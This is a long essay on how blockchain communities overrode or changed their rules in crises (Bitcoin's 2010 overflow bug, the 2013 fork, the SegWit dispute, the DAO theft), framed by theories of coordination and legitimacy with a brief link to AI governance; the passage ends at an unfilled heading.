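# Overriding the rules when nobody is in charge: crises in blockchains and internet infrastructure, and what they show for AI governance

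## How rules hold without an authority, and what legitimacy means

Some shared systems have no authority that can order every participant to comply. The best-known is Bitcoin, a digital currency that its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, announced in 2008. Another is Ethereum, a network that went online in 2015 and runs programs as well as payments. The system that matches internet names to addresses also depends on thousands of operators who choose for themselves whose records to follow. These arrangements usually work without anyone having to think about them. But sometimes following the rules exactly produces an outcome that many participants find intolerable, such as a thief keeping stolen money or a bug creating coins out of nothing. Someone then proposes to break or change the rules, and it is unclear who has the standing to decide. People who work on AI governance face a related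 difficulty with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter them, and with agreements between states that have no authority above them.

### One record, many copies

A blockchain is a ledger, a list of who paid whom or who owns what, that many computers each hold a copy of and no single party controls. Each of these computers, called a node, runs the protocol, the system's shared rules, and checks for itself that every new entry obeys them. Entries are added in batches called blocks. Each block contains a reference to the one before it, so nobody can alter an old entry without also changing every later block.

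On Bitcoin, miners propose each new block. *The blockchain folk theorem* (Biais, Bisière and colleagues, 2018) describes how they race to solve a numerical puzzle that is unrelated to the payments in the block and can be solved only by trial and error. The race therefore works as a lottery, in which a miner with a tenth of the computing power wins about a tenth of the draws. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. Every 2,016 blocks (about two weeks), the software resets the difficulty to keep the average gap between blocks at ten minutes. The winner collects newly created coins (12.5 bitcoins a block in 2018) but cannot spend them until 100 more blocks have followed. If two miners finish at nearly the same moment, the others build on whichever branch grows longer, and the miner of the losing block gets no reward. Ethereum used a similar method until 2022, when it replaced miners with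 validators, who deposit coins for the right to add blocks and forfeit them if they try to corrupt the record.

The rules hold without anyone giving an order. Suppose a miner solves the puzzle and writes herself a reward of 1,000 bitcoins. Every node discards her block, the next miner builds on the previous one, and she has wasted her electricity. But the nodes discard her block only because their owners run software that contains the limit on rewards. If all the owners installed a version that allowed 1,000 bitcoins, that would become the rule.

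The economists Arruñada and Garicano (2018), in *Blockchain*, compare this with Apple's app platform. Apple can impose a change on every app developer, including those who have already invested in the old version, whereas the operator of each blockchain node chooses which protocol to run. That protects participants from an owner who changes the terms once they have invested. It also makes it hard to introduce a change that helps the network as a whole but hurts some of its members, because those members need not install it.

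### Soft forks, hard forks, splits and overrides

Programmers call a change in a blockchain's rules a fork. A soft fork is a change that only tightens the rules. For example, Bitcoin adopted a block size limit of one megabyte in 2010, and cutting it to half a megabyte would be a soft fork. Nodes running the old software would still accept every new block under the lower limit, since it would also be under one megabyte. Miners running the old software might keep producing larger blocks, which upgraded nodes would reject. But if most of the computing power had upgraded, the chain of small blocks would grow faster, and those who hadn't upgraded would end up on it too.

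Raising the limit to two megabytes would be a hard fork, because it would allow blocks that older software rejects. A node running the old software would reject a 1.5-megabyte block and every later block built on it. Everyone would have to upgrade or be left on a separate chain.

If some participants upgrade and others refuse, the chain splits. On 1 August 2017, part of the Bitcoin community moved to larger blocks, creating Bitcoin Cash. The two chains share the same history up to that day and have kept separate records since. Anyone who owned one coin before the split owned one on each chain afterwards.

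An override uses the same machinery for a different purpose. It departs from the written rules once, to undo or prevent an outcome that they allow. In 2014 thieves took about two million dollars' worth of VeriCoin, a small currency, from an exchange called MintPal, and VeriCoin's developers reclaimed the coins with a hard fork. The same year the developers of Nxt, another small currency, proposed a hard fork after a theft of 1.75 million dollars, but the proposal failed. The victims got most of their money back by negotiating a ransom with the thief. Arruñada and Garicano, who report both cases, mention a claim that the outcomes differed because of the merits of each case. Merit may have mattered, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because a user who thinks a repair is right still has to ask whether anyone else will adopt it.

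### The coordination game

Suppose developers offer a repaired chain that undoes a theft. A user gains *a* on the repaired chain if the others go there, and *b* on the old chain if they stay. A chain that nobody else uses is worth nothing to her. If she expects a share *p* of the others to switch, then switching is worth *p* × *a* to her and staying is worth (1 − *p*) × *b*. She switches when

*p* × *a* > (1 − *p*) × *b*, that is, when *p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

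*Cascading Behavior in Networks* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2010) uses the same threshold to study how new habits spread among people who copy their neighbours.

Let *a* be 12 and *b* be 10. The threshold is 10/22, or about 45%. A user who expects 40% of the others to switch expects 4.8 from switching and 6 from staying, so she stays. A user who expects 50% to switch expects 6 from switching and 5 from staying, so she switches. Everyone in this example prefers the repaired chain, but if each of them expects only 40% to switch, nobody does, and they all end up with 10 when they could have had 12. This is a coordination failure, an outcome worse for everyone than one they could have reached by acting together. Each user made the right choice given what she expected, and the result confirms her doubt that enough others would switch.

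Another user has the opposite taste and thinks nobody should ever rewrite a ledger. She gets 10 on the repaired chain and 12 on the old one, so she switches against her own preference once she expects more than 12/22 of users, about 55%, to switch. When the expected share is between 45% and 55%, the two users follow their convictions. Outside that range, both do what they expect most others to do. Stronger convictions widen the range. A user who would get only 2 from the repaired chain stays on the old one until she expects about 86% to switch.

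The model crudely treats a chain's value as proportional to its following, but more careful models reach the same main result. In *Blockchains, coordination and forks*, Biais, Bisière and colleagues model a game in which six miners each adopt or refuse an upgrade. The game has one equilibrium in which all adopt it and another in which none does, however much some of them like the upgrade. (In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing course alone.) A lasting split is also possible, but it takes a strong motive. In their example, a chain with four miners pays three quarters of the full reward and a chain with two pays one quarter, so a pair of miners will hold out on their own chain only if its rules at least triple what a reward is worth to them. The split then becomes harder to undo over time, because the pair accumulate coins that would lose their value if either of them left, and they may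 stay even after the original advantage has faded.

Almost anything can move people from one equilibrium to the other, provided that everyone sees it. In their longer paper, Biais and colleagues add a "sunspot" to the model, a random public signal with no bearing on the merits of either chain. They prove that an equilibrium exists in which, once the signal passes a certain value, all the miners abandon the latest blocks and restart from an earlier one. Each miner follows because a block on a deserted branch is worthless. Those who mined the abandoned blocks lose their rewards, and nobody gains. The proof shows only that this can happen in the model, and nobody should expect real miners to act on a random signal.

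Real signals are more persuasive than sunspots. In the earlier example, users expected 40% of the others to switch, so they stayed put. Now the lead developers announce that they will support the repaired chain, and a large exchange promises to trade its coin. Users have learned nothing about whether the repair is right. But if each of them now expects half of the others to switch, switching is worth 6 and staying is worth 5, so they all switch, which is more than they expected. The announcement has to be public for this to work. The same message sent privately would do less, because no user could be sure that the others had received it. Arruñada and Garicano conclude that leaders, committees and votes on a blockchain hold nudging rights rather than decision rights, meaning they can only coordinate users' expectations.

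A well-designed vote is one way to send such a signal, but it may not prevent a split that people regret. In *Blockchain upgrades as a coordination game*, the economist Stephanie Hurder compared majority rule with quadratic voting, which lets a minority with strong preferences outvote a majority that cares less. The choice of method did not matter for very small changes, because nobody cared enough to leave, or for very large ones, because a split was the better outcome anyway. For changes in between, each method led to splits that at least one side regretted, though in different cases. Hurder also found that a split can last even when everyone regrets it, because no user gains by going back alone.

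### What makes a decision stick

In a March 2021 essay, later collected in *Proof of Stake*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin offered an explanation for why only some announcements change everyone's expectations. He calls an outcome legitimate if people broadly accept it and do their part to bring it about, each because they expect the others to do the same. In the game, legitimacy keeps *p* above the threshold.

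Buterin gives the example of the Ethereum Name Service, a registry of names ending in ".eth". Seven people hold its keys, and the code would let any four of them replace the registry with one that gives them all the best names. Buterin expects that users would then set up a new registry with the original owners restored, that applications would switch to it, and that the four would be left controlling a registry nobody uses. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about something that had not happened. His comparison of a soft fork enforced by miners with an attack that censors payments is harder to dismiss. In both cases, a majority of miners refuses blocks that the old rules allow, and Buterin holds that only legitimacy separates the two.

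Buterin lists six sources of it, without claiming that the list is complete:

- Force: someone convinces everyone that resistance is hopeless, and each person submits because she expects the others to be too scared to resist.
- Continuity: whatever was legitimate yesterday is legitimate today by default.
- Fairness: the outcome satisfies an intuitive notion of what is fair.
- Process: the outcome comes from a procedure that people already accept, as laws come from a parliament.
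- Performance: the procedure has produced results that satisfy people. Buterin's example is a successful dictatorship.
- Participation: people took part in the choice and want to stay consistent with what they did.

In a dispute over an override, these sources of legitimacy support different sides. Continuity favours the old chain, because people expect each other to stay on it unless someone speaks up. Advocates of a repair therefore need another source, such as fairness (the thief should not keep the money) or a vote. The list gives no way to tell which source will win. This is a weakness, because afterwards one can nearly always find a source that fits the winning side.

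Buterin's concept is also purely descriptive, so an outcome can be legitimate in this sense and still be horrible. Political theorists usually require more. In *Limitations of Trust and Legitimacy in Blockchain*, Curry starts from power that citizens see as rightfully held, and asks who takes part in decisions, how the process runs and whose interests the results serve. Curry argues that blockchains fall short on these counts and still borrow much of their legitimacy from elsewhere, mainly the state. A user who follows the crowd onto a repaired chain adds to its legitimacy as Buterin defines it, but she may still think the crowd had no right to decide, in which case she does not see its power as legitimate in Curry's sense.

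The number of people who follow an authority doesn't show whether it is in fact justified. A network may accept a reversal that nobody had the right to order, and a court may have the right to order the return of stolen coins even if no node will carry out the order.

### Leaving and complaining

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman described two options for dissatisfied customers or citizens. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, protest or vote, which he called voice. *Exit, voice, and forking* (Berg and Berg, 2020) adds the fork as a further option for users who reject a decision. A fork is a form of exit, but a group makes it together and takes along a copy of the existing institutions and shared history, which dissatisfied shareholders cannot do when they leave a company.

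Copying the software and the ledger costs next to nothing, but a dissenter who wants to leave must also ask, in Hurder's words, "can I convince enough other people to leave with me". Dissenters therefore face the same coordination game among themselves. In *Now the Code Runs Itself*, Reijers, Wuisman and colleagues (2018) apply to blockchains Hirschman's point that people who can easily leave have less reason to stay and argue. They add that exit is voluntary only while it is affordable. If a hard fork would wipe out the savings of everyone who opposed it, it would be hard to say that those who went along had consented. Exit by hard fork may also be becoming less available. *Disruptive Secession Displaced* documents a decline in hard forks as a means of secession as networks mature and other institutional arrangements take their place.

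### Who decides when the code fails

Many blockchain designers hoped to avoid the problem by writing the procedure for changing the rules into the protocol, so that no person or faction could impose its will on the others. Tezos, for example, is a blockchain whose participants approve amendments through the software, including amendments to the amendment procedure. Reijers and colleagues argue that this hope cannot be fulfilled, drawing on a dispute between two twentieth-century jurists.

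Hans Kelsen held that a law is valid if its makers followed the procedure that a higher law lays down, whatever the law's content. The chain of authorisation ends in a "basic norm", which the legal system presupposes but does not contain. Reijers and colleagues find the same structure in a blockchain. A payment is valid if it passes the protocol's tests, no matter who is paying whom or for what, and nothing in the code establishes that people ought to follow it.

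Carl Schmitt, from whom Reijers and colleagues distance themselves because he later supported Nazism, objected that legal rules presuppose a normal situation. In an emergency, somebody must decide that the situation is no longer normal, and that person or body is the real sovereign. On this argument, a blockchain's code covers only the cases that its writers foresaw. Sooner or later, something happens that the code permits but the community will not accept, such as the 2016 theft from The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum. The code then contains either no remedy or the wrong one, so people have to act outside it and decide whether there is an emergency, what to do about it and when it is over. People who already have influence will make these decisions.

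The writers of a protocol can also put an emergency procedure into the code, naming in advance who may act in the emergencies they can imagine. This is useful, and constitutions do it too. Reijers and colleagues cite the state of emergency that France declared after the Paris attacks of 2015. But someone must still judge that an emergency exists, and the power can be used beyond its purpose. The president of Weimar Germany used an emergency article to dissolve parliament, which opened the way to dictatorship. An emergency procedure also cannot guarantee that the owners of the nodes will go along, or provide for an emergency in which the named body is itself the problem.

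Reijers and colleagues go further and call Ethereum's developers and foundation its sovereign. In their view, node owners who install an override merely ratify a decision that others have already made. This is hard to reconcile with the mere nudging that Arruñada and Garicano describe. Judging by the game, both views seem partly right. A group that everyone watches can select the outcome, and a lone dissenter gains nothing by holding out. But the group's power lasts only as long as people expect one another to follow. Nxt's developers proposed a hard fork and failed to get it adopted.

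Power of this kind invites capture, in which a narrow interest takes control of a shared decision process and uses it for its own ends. Reijers and colleagues warn of private interests that "usurp" governance by code through channels outside it. In January 2018, ten mining pools, groups of miners who work together, had about 95% of Bitcoin's computing power, according to Biais and colleagues. That share gave the pools the means to bend the rules in their own favour, but it is not evidence that they did. The risk is plainest in a token vote, where each unit of currency counts as one vote, because anyone with enough money can buy control.

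Capture differs from coordination failure in that somebody benefits from it, and a remedy for coordination failure can make capture more likely. A small group whose signals everyone follows can move a network out of a bad equilibrium, but that influence also makes the group the most attractive target for capture.

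## Bitcoin: two emergencies settled in hours and a dispute that lasted years, 2010–2017

In 2010 and 2013, a small group that other users trusted had to move the whole Bitcoin network onto one chain quickly, and it succeeded both times. From 2015 to 2017, Bitcoin's users argued over how many payments the network should carry, and each side accused the other of using such a group to take control of the rules.

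### 184 billion coins from nothing

Bitcoin's rules limit the total supply to 21 million coins. On 15 August 2010 a miner added block 74,638, which contained a transaction that created about 184 billion coins.

The bug was in how the software added amounts. It stored them in a format that could hold no more than about 92.2 billion coins, and a sum above that maximum wrapped round to a negative number. The forum user lfm, in *overflow bug SERIOUS*, reported that the transaction paid out two amounts, each just under the maximum. The software checked that neither payment was negative and that their total did not exceed the half a coin the sender was spending. The total should have been 184 billion coins, but it wrapped round to minus 0.01, so the transaction passed both checks.

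The developer Jeff Garzik raised the alarm about an hour later, at 18:08 UTC. LearnBitcoin, a reference site, puts Satoshi Nakamoto's first draft of a fix at 20:59 and the finished change to the source code at 21:35. The new version rejected any transaction that paid out more than 21 million coins, whether in a single output or in total. Because this only tightened the rules, it was a soft fork. Nodes that installed it rejected block 74,638 and every block after it, and the miners among them resumed from block 74,637.

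The patched nodes started behind because most of the network was still extending the bad chain. Nakamoto asked people to stop mining until they had upgraded, since every block they added to the bad chain put the good chain further behind. One forum member doubted that this would work, because the community was already "too big and distributed" for quick voluntary action. To upgrade, users had to shut down, delete their copy of the ledger or replace it with an older one that another member kept on a server, and then install the new version. Nakamoto said the next day that code to do this automatically would have taken too long to write carefully. Patched nodes also had trouble finding each other at first, so in another thread, *0.3.10.1 Question on where block should be*, Nakamoto asked people to post their addresses.

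Still, two or three hours after the release, more than half of the nodes connected to Nakamoto's were running it. The good chain overtook the bad one about fifteen hours after the bug was triggered, around block 74,689 by Nakamoto's estimate or at block 74,691 according to Bitcoin Wiki's *Value overflow incident*. The nodes that had not upgraded then switched too, because their rules allowed every block on the good chain and it was now the longer one. The 184 billion coins disappeared from their ledgers as well, whether or not their operators knew about the problem.

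This was an override, because the code had allowed the coins and the patch cancelled them afterwards. A few miners lost the 50 coins they had earned for each block on the bad chain. Ordinary payments moved to the good chain and only had to wait for confirmation again. Nobody in the 68-post forum thread argued for keeping the new coins. Keeping them would have raised the supply to 8,800 times what was promised and made the currency worthless to everyone, probably including whoever created them.

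### Two versions, two chains

The second emergency arose from version 0.8 of the software, an upgrade released in February 2013 that used a different database from earlier versions. The old database placed a lock on each part of the ledger it was working on, and the developers had set it up with 10,000 locks. If a block drew on too many earlier transactions, it would use up all the locks and the node would reject it. *BIP 50*, the official post-mortem (Andresen, 2013), acknowledges that this limit had become a rule without anyone intending or noticing it. (BIPs, or Bitcoin Improvement Proposals, are the numbered documents in which developers propose and record changes.) LearnBitcoin's *BIP 50* explains that the limit differed from one machine to the next because it depended on how each node's database happened to be laid out.

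On 11 March 2013 a miner produced a block that drew on more earlier payments than any before it. Nodes running version 0.8 of the Bitcoin software accepted it, but many older nodes rejected it, so the chain split. About 60% of the mining power was on the 0.8 side, so that chain would keep growing faster, but those older nodes would reject it however long it became.

The developers worked out what to do in a public chat channel. *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork*, an annotated log from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, shows how they reached a decision in about 40 minutes. Pieter Wuille, one of the main developers, sent out an email suggesting that everyone upgrade to version 0.8. Gavin Andresen, the lead developer, also leaned towards the 0.8 chain, because the "first rule of bitcoin" is that the majority of mining power wins. Luke Dashjr pointed out that every version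 would accept the older chain, but only version 0.8 would accept the newer one. Wuille agreed, adding that even if 90% of mining power were on 0.8, merchants with older software would still be at risk, and nobody could make every user upgrade at once. If enough miners went back to version 0.7, however, the older chain would become the longer one and everybody would end up on it. As in 2010, the stricter rules needed only a majority of the mining power behind them, and the other nodes would follow without their owners doing anything.

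Dashjr had started contacting mining pool operators at 23:13, and one of them, Michael Marsee, was already in the channel. His pool, BTC Guild, had somewhere between 20% and 30% of all mining power. At 23:43 Marsee wrote that BTC Guild could "single handedly" return the majority to version 0.7, and asked only for confirmation that this was right. Wuille thought it was, but wanted the others to agree first. Garzik and Andresen agreed within two minutes. Wuille then told another pool operator in the channel to downgrade as well. Marek Palatinus, who ran the pool Slush, also downgraded. Andresen used a special key, held by a few developers, to alert nodes that miners should stop mining on 0.8. At 00:29 Wuille posted a public notice that BTC Guild was switching and that the old chain would therefore soon have the majority.

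The two pools gave up the rewards for the blocks they had mined on the 0.8 chain. *BIP 50* records that this cost them "significant amounts of money", and Marsee complained in the channel of having lost too much already. In all, miners abandoned 24 blocks. The reward was then 25 bitcoins per block, so those blocks were worth 600 bitcoins before fees.

Marsee may have agreed out of public spirit, but Princeton CITP points out that the move also made commercial sense. If the older chain was going to win anyway, every extra block on the 0.8 chain was wasted work, so it was better to leave early. A small miner could only guess whether enough others would move to make switching profitable. BTC Guild was large enough to decide the outcome by moving, and once Wuille announced that it had moved, the only sensible choice for everyone else was to follow. If mining had been split among thousands of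 small miners, each would probably have waited for the others.

A reader commenting on the Princeton analysis thinks the miners were really following the exchanges and merchants. The reader quotes two lines from the chat log. One shows Marsee already working on the rollback at 23:31, twelve minutes before asking for confirmation. In the other, Dashjr asks which chain the exchange Mt. Gox is on. Two lines can't establish the reader's claim, but they do suggest that Marsee was not simply waiting for the developers' orders.

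The split lasted six hours according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Network Shaken by Blockchain Fork* (2013), and nearly eight according to LearnBitcoin. During the split, one user spent the same $10,000 twice at the payment company OKPay, just to prove that it was possible, and then published the details. The price of bitcoin fell 25%, then recovered almost completely.

Not everyone thinks the intervention was necessary. Vitalik Buterin argued that if the developers had done nothing, the network would have carried on, and users of older versions would have had to upgrade. Princeton CITP replies that many miners leave their machines unattended, so the split would have lasted for days and given real thieves time to copy the trick. Dashjr's point about which chain every version could accept makes CITP's view more convincing. Waiting would probably have produced a single chain eventually, but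 only after many people had acted, whereas the downgrade needed only a few.

The developers later made the change they had avoided that night, a hard fork, but with five months' notice instead of as an emergency. They released temporary limits that kept all versions on the same chain, patched the older versions and spent months sending out warnings. On 16 August 2013 the network accepted a block that unpatched nodes could not accept, which left those nodes behind.

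### A question with no right answer

In both emergencies nearly everyone wanted a single chain without the faulty block or the impossible coins, and the people who could bring that about were few enough to talk on a forum or in a chat channel. The developers in 2013 disagreed at first about which chain to choose, but none of them wanted two. The Princeton analysis contrasts this with the dispute over block size, which had no correct answer, no agreed place for debate and no group that users trusted to make economic decisions.

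The technical question was whether to raise the limit of one megabyte per block, which left room for only a few payments a second. As more people used the network, they had to outbid each other for space, and fees rose. One camp wanted a higher limit. The other pointed out that every node has to download, check and store every block, so larger blocks would make running a node more expensive, and eventually perhaps only companies would check that miners were following the rules. It preferred to handle small payments in separate systems built on top of Bitcoin.

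In December 2015 developers of Bitcoin Core, the software that most nodes run, proposed a soft fork called Segregated Witness, or SegWit. It moved the signatures that authorise payments into a part of the block that the old limit did not count, which made room for more payments. It also fixed a flaw that let other people alter a payment's identifying code before a miner recorded it, which had made it harder to build systems on top of Bitcoin. But SegWit did not change the limit itself, and it added far less space than people who wanted larger blocks thought the network needed.

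### How one pool in twenty could block a change

The developers used the soft-fork procedure from *BIP 9* (Wuille, Todd and colleagues, 2015) for SegWit. Miners mark their blocks to show that they are ready for a change. The software counts the marks in each two-week period of 2,016 blocks, and if at least 1,916 blocks (95%) carry the mark, the change takes effect after one more period. If no period reaches that threshold within a year, the change fails.

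So 101 unmarked blocks in a period are enough to stop a change. Because mining is random, a pool with exactly 5% of the computing power would find about that many blocks in an average period, and would stop the change about half the time. With 7%, it would almost certainly stop the change in every period for a year, even if every other miner was in favour.

The marks were designed for miners "to signal readiness" (Bitcoin Core, 2016), not to give them a veto. The high threshold had a technical purpose. If a soft fork takes effect while many miners are still running old software, some of them will produce blocks that upgraded nodes reject. Timón (2015), in *Version bits with timeout and delay*, argued that 95% was safer and would waste fewer blocks. A miner who hasn't upgraded only delays a change that nobody minds, but can hold up a controversial one indefinitely by doing nothing, and nobody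 else can tell whether the reason is opposition, laziness or a wish to get something in return.

The threshold was not even a reliable test of readiness. In *Moving towards user activated soft fork activation*, the pseudonymous developer shaolinfry (2017) recalled an earlier soft fork for which 95% of the mining power had signalled. About half of it was not checking the new rules, and miners built on an invalid block by mistake. The developer also objected that people had come to read the signals as votes, although nodes decide whether a block is valid.

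Miners could signal for SegWit from 15 November 2016. In May and early June 2017, only about 30% of blocks did so, according to LearnBitcoin's *BIP 148 (UASF)*. Even a simple majority rule would not have approved SegWit at that point, so the 95% threshold explains less of the deadlock than people often suppose. The threshold mattered more for bargaining, because a deal would have to satisfy almost every large pool.

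### Two ways round the miners

Two groups tried to break the deadlock, and they went about it in opposite ways.

shaolinfry's answer was to let the nodes set a deadline. As Fry (2017), in *BIP 148*, specified it, nodes that installed the proposal would reject every block that did not signal for SegWit, from 1 August 2017 until SegWit was secure. People called this a user-activated soft fork. If hardly anyone installed it, those who did would strand themselves on a chain with few miners. But if exchanges and merchants installed it, a miner who refused to signal would be earning coins that those businesses did not recognise.

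BIP 148 posed a further threat to miners who refused to signal. Because it only tightened the rules, ordinary nodes would accept its chain if that chain ever became the longer one, just as unpatched nodes had accepted the corrected chain in 2010. Those miners might then lose everything they had earned since 1 August. Miners on the BIP 148 chain did not face this risk, because its nodes would never switch to a chain with unmarked blocks, but their coins might turn out to be worth very little.

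Some developers who wanted SegWit still disliked the plan. In the mailing-list thread *I do not support the BIP 148 UASF*, one supporter conceded that the plan was not ideal and might split the chain, but knew of nothing more practical.

The other group was made up of companies. On 23 May 2017, at a conference in New York, the investment firm Digital Currency Group announced a deal that became known as the New York Agreement. Fifty-eight companies in 22 countries signed it, but no Bitcoin Core developers did. LearnBitcoin's *New York Agreement (NYA)* reports that the companies claimed to represent about 83% of the mining power and 20.5 million wallets. Their plan, called SegWit2x, was to activate SegWit once 80% of the mining power supported it, and then raise the block size limit to two megabytes by a hard fork within six months.

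The first half went quickly. Miners adopted BIP 91, a measure with an 80% threshold under which they would reject any block that did not signal for SegWit. Fortune's *Bitcoin Averts Split Into Two Currencies* (2017) reported that support reached nearly 100% on 21 July, and from 23 July every block signalled. This also satisfied the original 95% rule, because rejecting non-signalling blocks had in effect removed the minority's veto. SegWit took effect in August. When BIP 148 came into force on 1 August, it had no blocks left to reject, and CoinDesk's *Bitcoin UASF Proposal Quietly Activates* (2017) found that it had little effect.

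The timing allowed both groups to claim credit. The leaders of SegWit2x wrote that their project had broken the deadlock, and their agreement did give miners something in return for supporting SegWit. BIP 148 had expressed hope that miners would respond before its deadline, which gave them a reason to hurry, and every block was signalling for SegWit about a week before that date.

### Each side's case, and each side's charge of capture

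The companies had a serious case, because they dealt with the customers who were paying the higher fees and could do nothing about the cause. In CoinDesk's *Bitcoin's New Scaling 'Agreement'*, Paul Puey, who ran the wallet company Airbitz, said that people who thought it acceptable for Bitcoin to carry so few payments were "horribly wrong". Erik Voorhees of the exchange ShapeShift, one of the signatories, admitted that a hard fork might split the network but thought stagnation was becoming the bigger danger. Some miners and developers had already tried to compromise in 2016, when they agreed in Hong Kong on a timetable for both SegWit and a two-megabyte hard fork, but they missed both dates.

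From this point of view, the Core developers had captured the process. They never had to win a vote, because the limit stayed in place if they declined to raise it in the software most people used. Their defenders could answer that nobody had to run Core's software, and that too few people had switched when rivals such as Bitcoin Classic offered larger blocks in 2016. But this doesn't prove that users preferred Core, since they may have stayed only because they expected others to. Jeff Garzik, who by then ran a company that had signed the agreement, partly blamed businesses themselves, which he said "free-rode on Core" instead of paying for development.

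The opponents' best argument was about consent. People who disliked SegWit could keep running their old nodes, but the two-megabyte hard fork would not give users that choice. The companies also had not released any code when they announced the fork, and Matt Corallo, a developer, complained that they had ignored all the feedback from people who had worked on the protocol. Opponents also worried that if a meeting of companies could change this rule over the objections of many users, another meeting might one day change the limit of 21 million coins.

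Opponents of the agreement also alleged capture. Ben Gorlick of Blockstream, a company that funded two Core developers and had declined to attend the meeting, accused the signatories of "creating a false majority". Digital Currency Group, which had organised the agreement, owned stakes in at least seven of the companies backing it. It also owned CoinDesk, which disclosed these interests at the end of its report. These stakes are a good reason not to treat the signatories as independent, but they don't show that the firm was giving them instructions, since it also owned part of Blockstream.

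The claims that the developers or the companies had captured Bitcoin are both overstated. The developers could withhold a change, but they couldn't impose one. The companies had enough money and mining power to create a new chain, but they couldn't make users accept it as Bitcoin.

What the two sides lacked was a test of consent that both would accept. Miners' signals are costly to fake, but they represent only miners. Counting nodes is worse, since one person can run hundreds of them. Lists of companies leave out people who hold their own coins. One signatory told CoinDesk's *Bitcoin's 'Segwit2x' Scaling Proposal* that support from roughly 75% of businesses, miners and users would be enough, without explaining how to measure it. At the New York conference, the audience of a panel even voted on whether to make changes easier, as IBTimes UK's *Consensus 2017 audience votes to clear Bitcoin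 log-jam* reported. Stephen Pair of the payments company BitPay would have left it to the market to decide which chain was called Bitcoin. That would at least have produced an answer, but only after a split. (The same lack of a test has returned in the argument of 2025–2026 over freezing coins with weakened signatures.)

### One group leaves and the other gives up

Some supporters of larger blocks split off on 1 August to create Bitcoin Cash instead of waiting for the second half of the New York Agreement. They did not need a majority or anyone's permission, because they were not trying to move the rest of the network to their new chain.

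SegWit2x was harder because its backers wanted the whole network to move to the two-megabyte chain and that chain to be Bitcoin. The fork was planned for about 16 November (CoinDesk, 2017). On 8 November, Mike Belshe, who ran the wallet company BitGo, called it off in an email that five other project leaders also signed. They still believed in larger blocks, but they conceded that they had "not built sufficient consensus" and that going ahead could divide the community (quoted in full in Carvalho, 2017, *Segwit2x Final Steps*). Six months earlier they had claimed 83% of the mining power, which would have been far more than enough in 2010 or 2013. It was not enough for a hard fork that many users did not want, because those users' nodes would have rejected the new blocks however many miners produced them.

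The signatories couldn't cancel the plan for everyone, either. The next day, an anonymous group called bitPico announced that it controlled 30% of the mining power and would fork anyway (bitPico, 2017, *Segwit2x Final Steps*), but no important chain resulted. A week after the cancellation, Smith told a member of the same mailing list that Bitcoin had become a store of value and was no longer meant for buying coffee (Smith, 2017, *Segwit2x Final Steps*). He suggested that anyone who wanted a coin to spend should look into Bitcoin Cash.

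## Ethereum reverses the DAO theft, 2016

In June 2016, someone took about 3.7 million ether, Ethereum's currency, from The DAO, an investment fund that was itself a program running on the network. The fund's code had allowed the withdrawals, and Ethereum's own software had worked as it should. That made the crisis harder than Bitcoin's emergencies of 2010 and 2013, when the network's software had gone wrong and nearly everyone wanted a repair. Ethereum's users had about a month to decide whether to take the money back. Most chose to, and some of the others kept the old chain going.

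### A fund made of code

"DAO" stands for decentralised autonomous organisation, one whose rules run as software. This one had about 900 lines of code and no managers. Slock.it, a small company, designed it partly in the hope of getting money from it to build electronic door locks. Investors sent ether to the program and received tokens, which they used to vote on what projects to fund. DuPont estimates in *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance* that between 10,000 and 20,000 people invested from 30 April to 28 May 2016. They put in just under 12 million ether, about 14% of all ether in existence. Vice valued their investment at more than 150 million dollars.

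Investors who disagreed with the majority could leave through a "split", which moved their share of the money into a new fund, called a child DAO. The flaw was that the program moved an investor's share before setting her old balance to zero. In between, it called her address, and if that address belonged to another program, that program could request the same split again. Her balance still showed the full amount, so The DAO would pay her again. An attacker entitled to 100 ether who made the request 20 times would collect 2,000.

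On 26 May three researchers called for a moratorium on The DAO because of other weaknesses in its design, and in early June developers publicly described the repeated-withdrawal bug in similar programs. Slock.it's Stephan Tual assured investors on 12 June that no funds were at risk. The company was preparing a corrected version, but The DAO had no managers who could install it. Token holders would first have to approve it in a vote after a proposed two-week review, and the attack came on 17 June, before they had done so.

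The attacker took 3,689,577 ether, about 30% of the fund. Hacking Distributed (2016) valued the stolen ether at around 53 million dollars. Developers gathered in a private chat channel and asked the main exchanges to stop trading ether, and the exchanges agreed after some resistance. Volunteers who called themselves Robin Hood then used the same flaw to take the remaining 70% before the attacker could.

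The attacker still couldn't spend the money, because it was in a child DAO with the same waiting periods as the original. Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, told users on the first day that the attacker could withdraw nothing for about 27 days. Slock.it had built in the delay for other reasons, but it gave the community time to decide whether to reverse the theft before the attacker could withdraw the money.

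### Leave it alone, or freeze it

The first option was to do nothing. Hacking Distributed estimated that investors would then lose between 30% and 100% of their money, depending on how the contest between the attacker and the volunteers turned out. Opponents of a fork later argued that the loss would have been smaller. According to Ethereum Classic's *Genesis*, a history written from the objectors' side, the volunteers could have followed the attacker into each new child DAO and split it again, keeping either side from getting the money out until the attacker gave up or negotiated. This might have worked, but it relied on volunteers countering every move for as long as the attacker continued. They stopped doing so on the old chain after the hard fork, so nobody knows how long they could have lasted.

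The second option was a soft fork to freeze the money. *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) announced a version of Geth, the most widely used Ethereum software, that let miners vote on the freeze. Miners could already adjust the limit on computation per block, which stood at about 4.7 million units of "gas". Those who wanted the freeze would lower the limit, and those who didn't upgrade counted as voting no. If the limit was at or below 4 million when the chain reached block 1,800,000, due around 30 June, upgraded miners would refuse every transaction that took money out of The DAO or its offshoots.

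Two days before the deadline, Hacking Distributed showed that the freeze would open the network to attack. Normally, whoever sends a program to the network pays gas for each step, even if the program fails. Under the freeze, a miner would have to run a program to find out whether it touched The DAO, and if it did, discard it and collect no fee. An attacker could therefore send programs that did a million pointless calculations before calling The DAO, and could get miners to run them first by promising a very high fee. This would cost the attacker almost nothing and could leave most blocks empty. Miners couldn't screen the programs out beforehand, because there is no general way to tell what a program will do without running it.

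Lange (2016), in *Security Alert*, confirmed the problem the same day on behalf of the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that paid for much of Ethereum's development. He also noted that miners could still vote the freeze down. The soft fork was abandoned as a result. Bitcoin's 2010 patch did not have this problem, because a node only had to check the amounts in a transaction to determine whether to reject it.

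### Twelve million ether in one block

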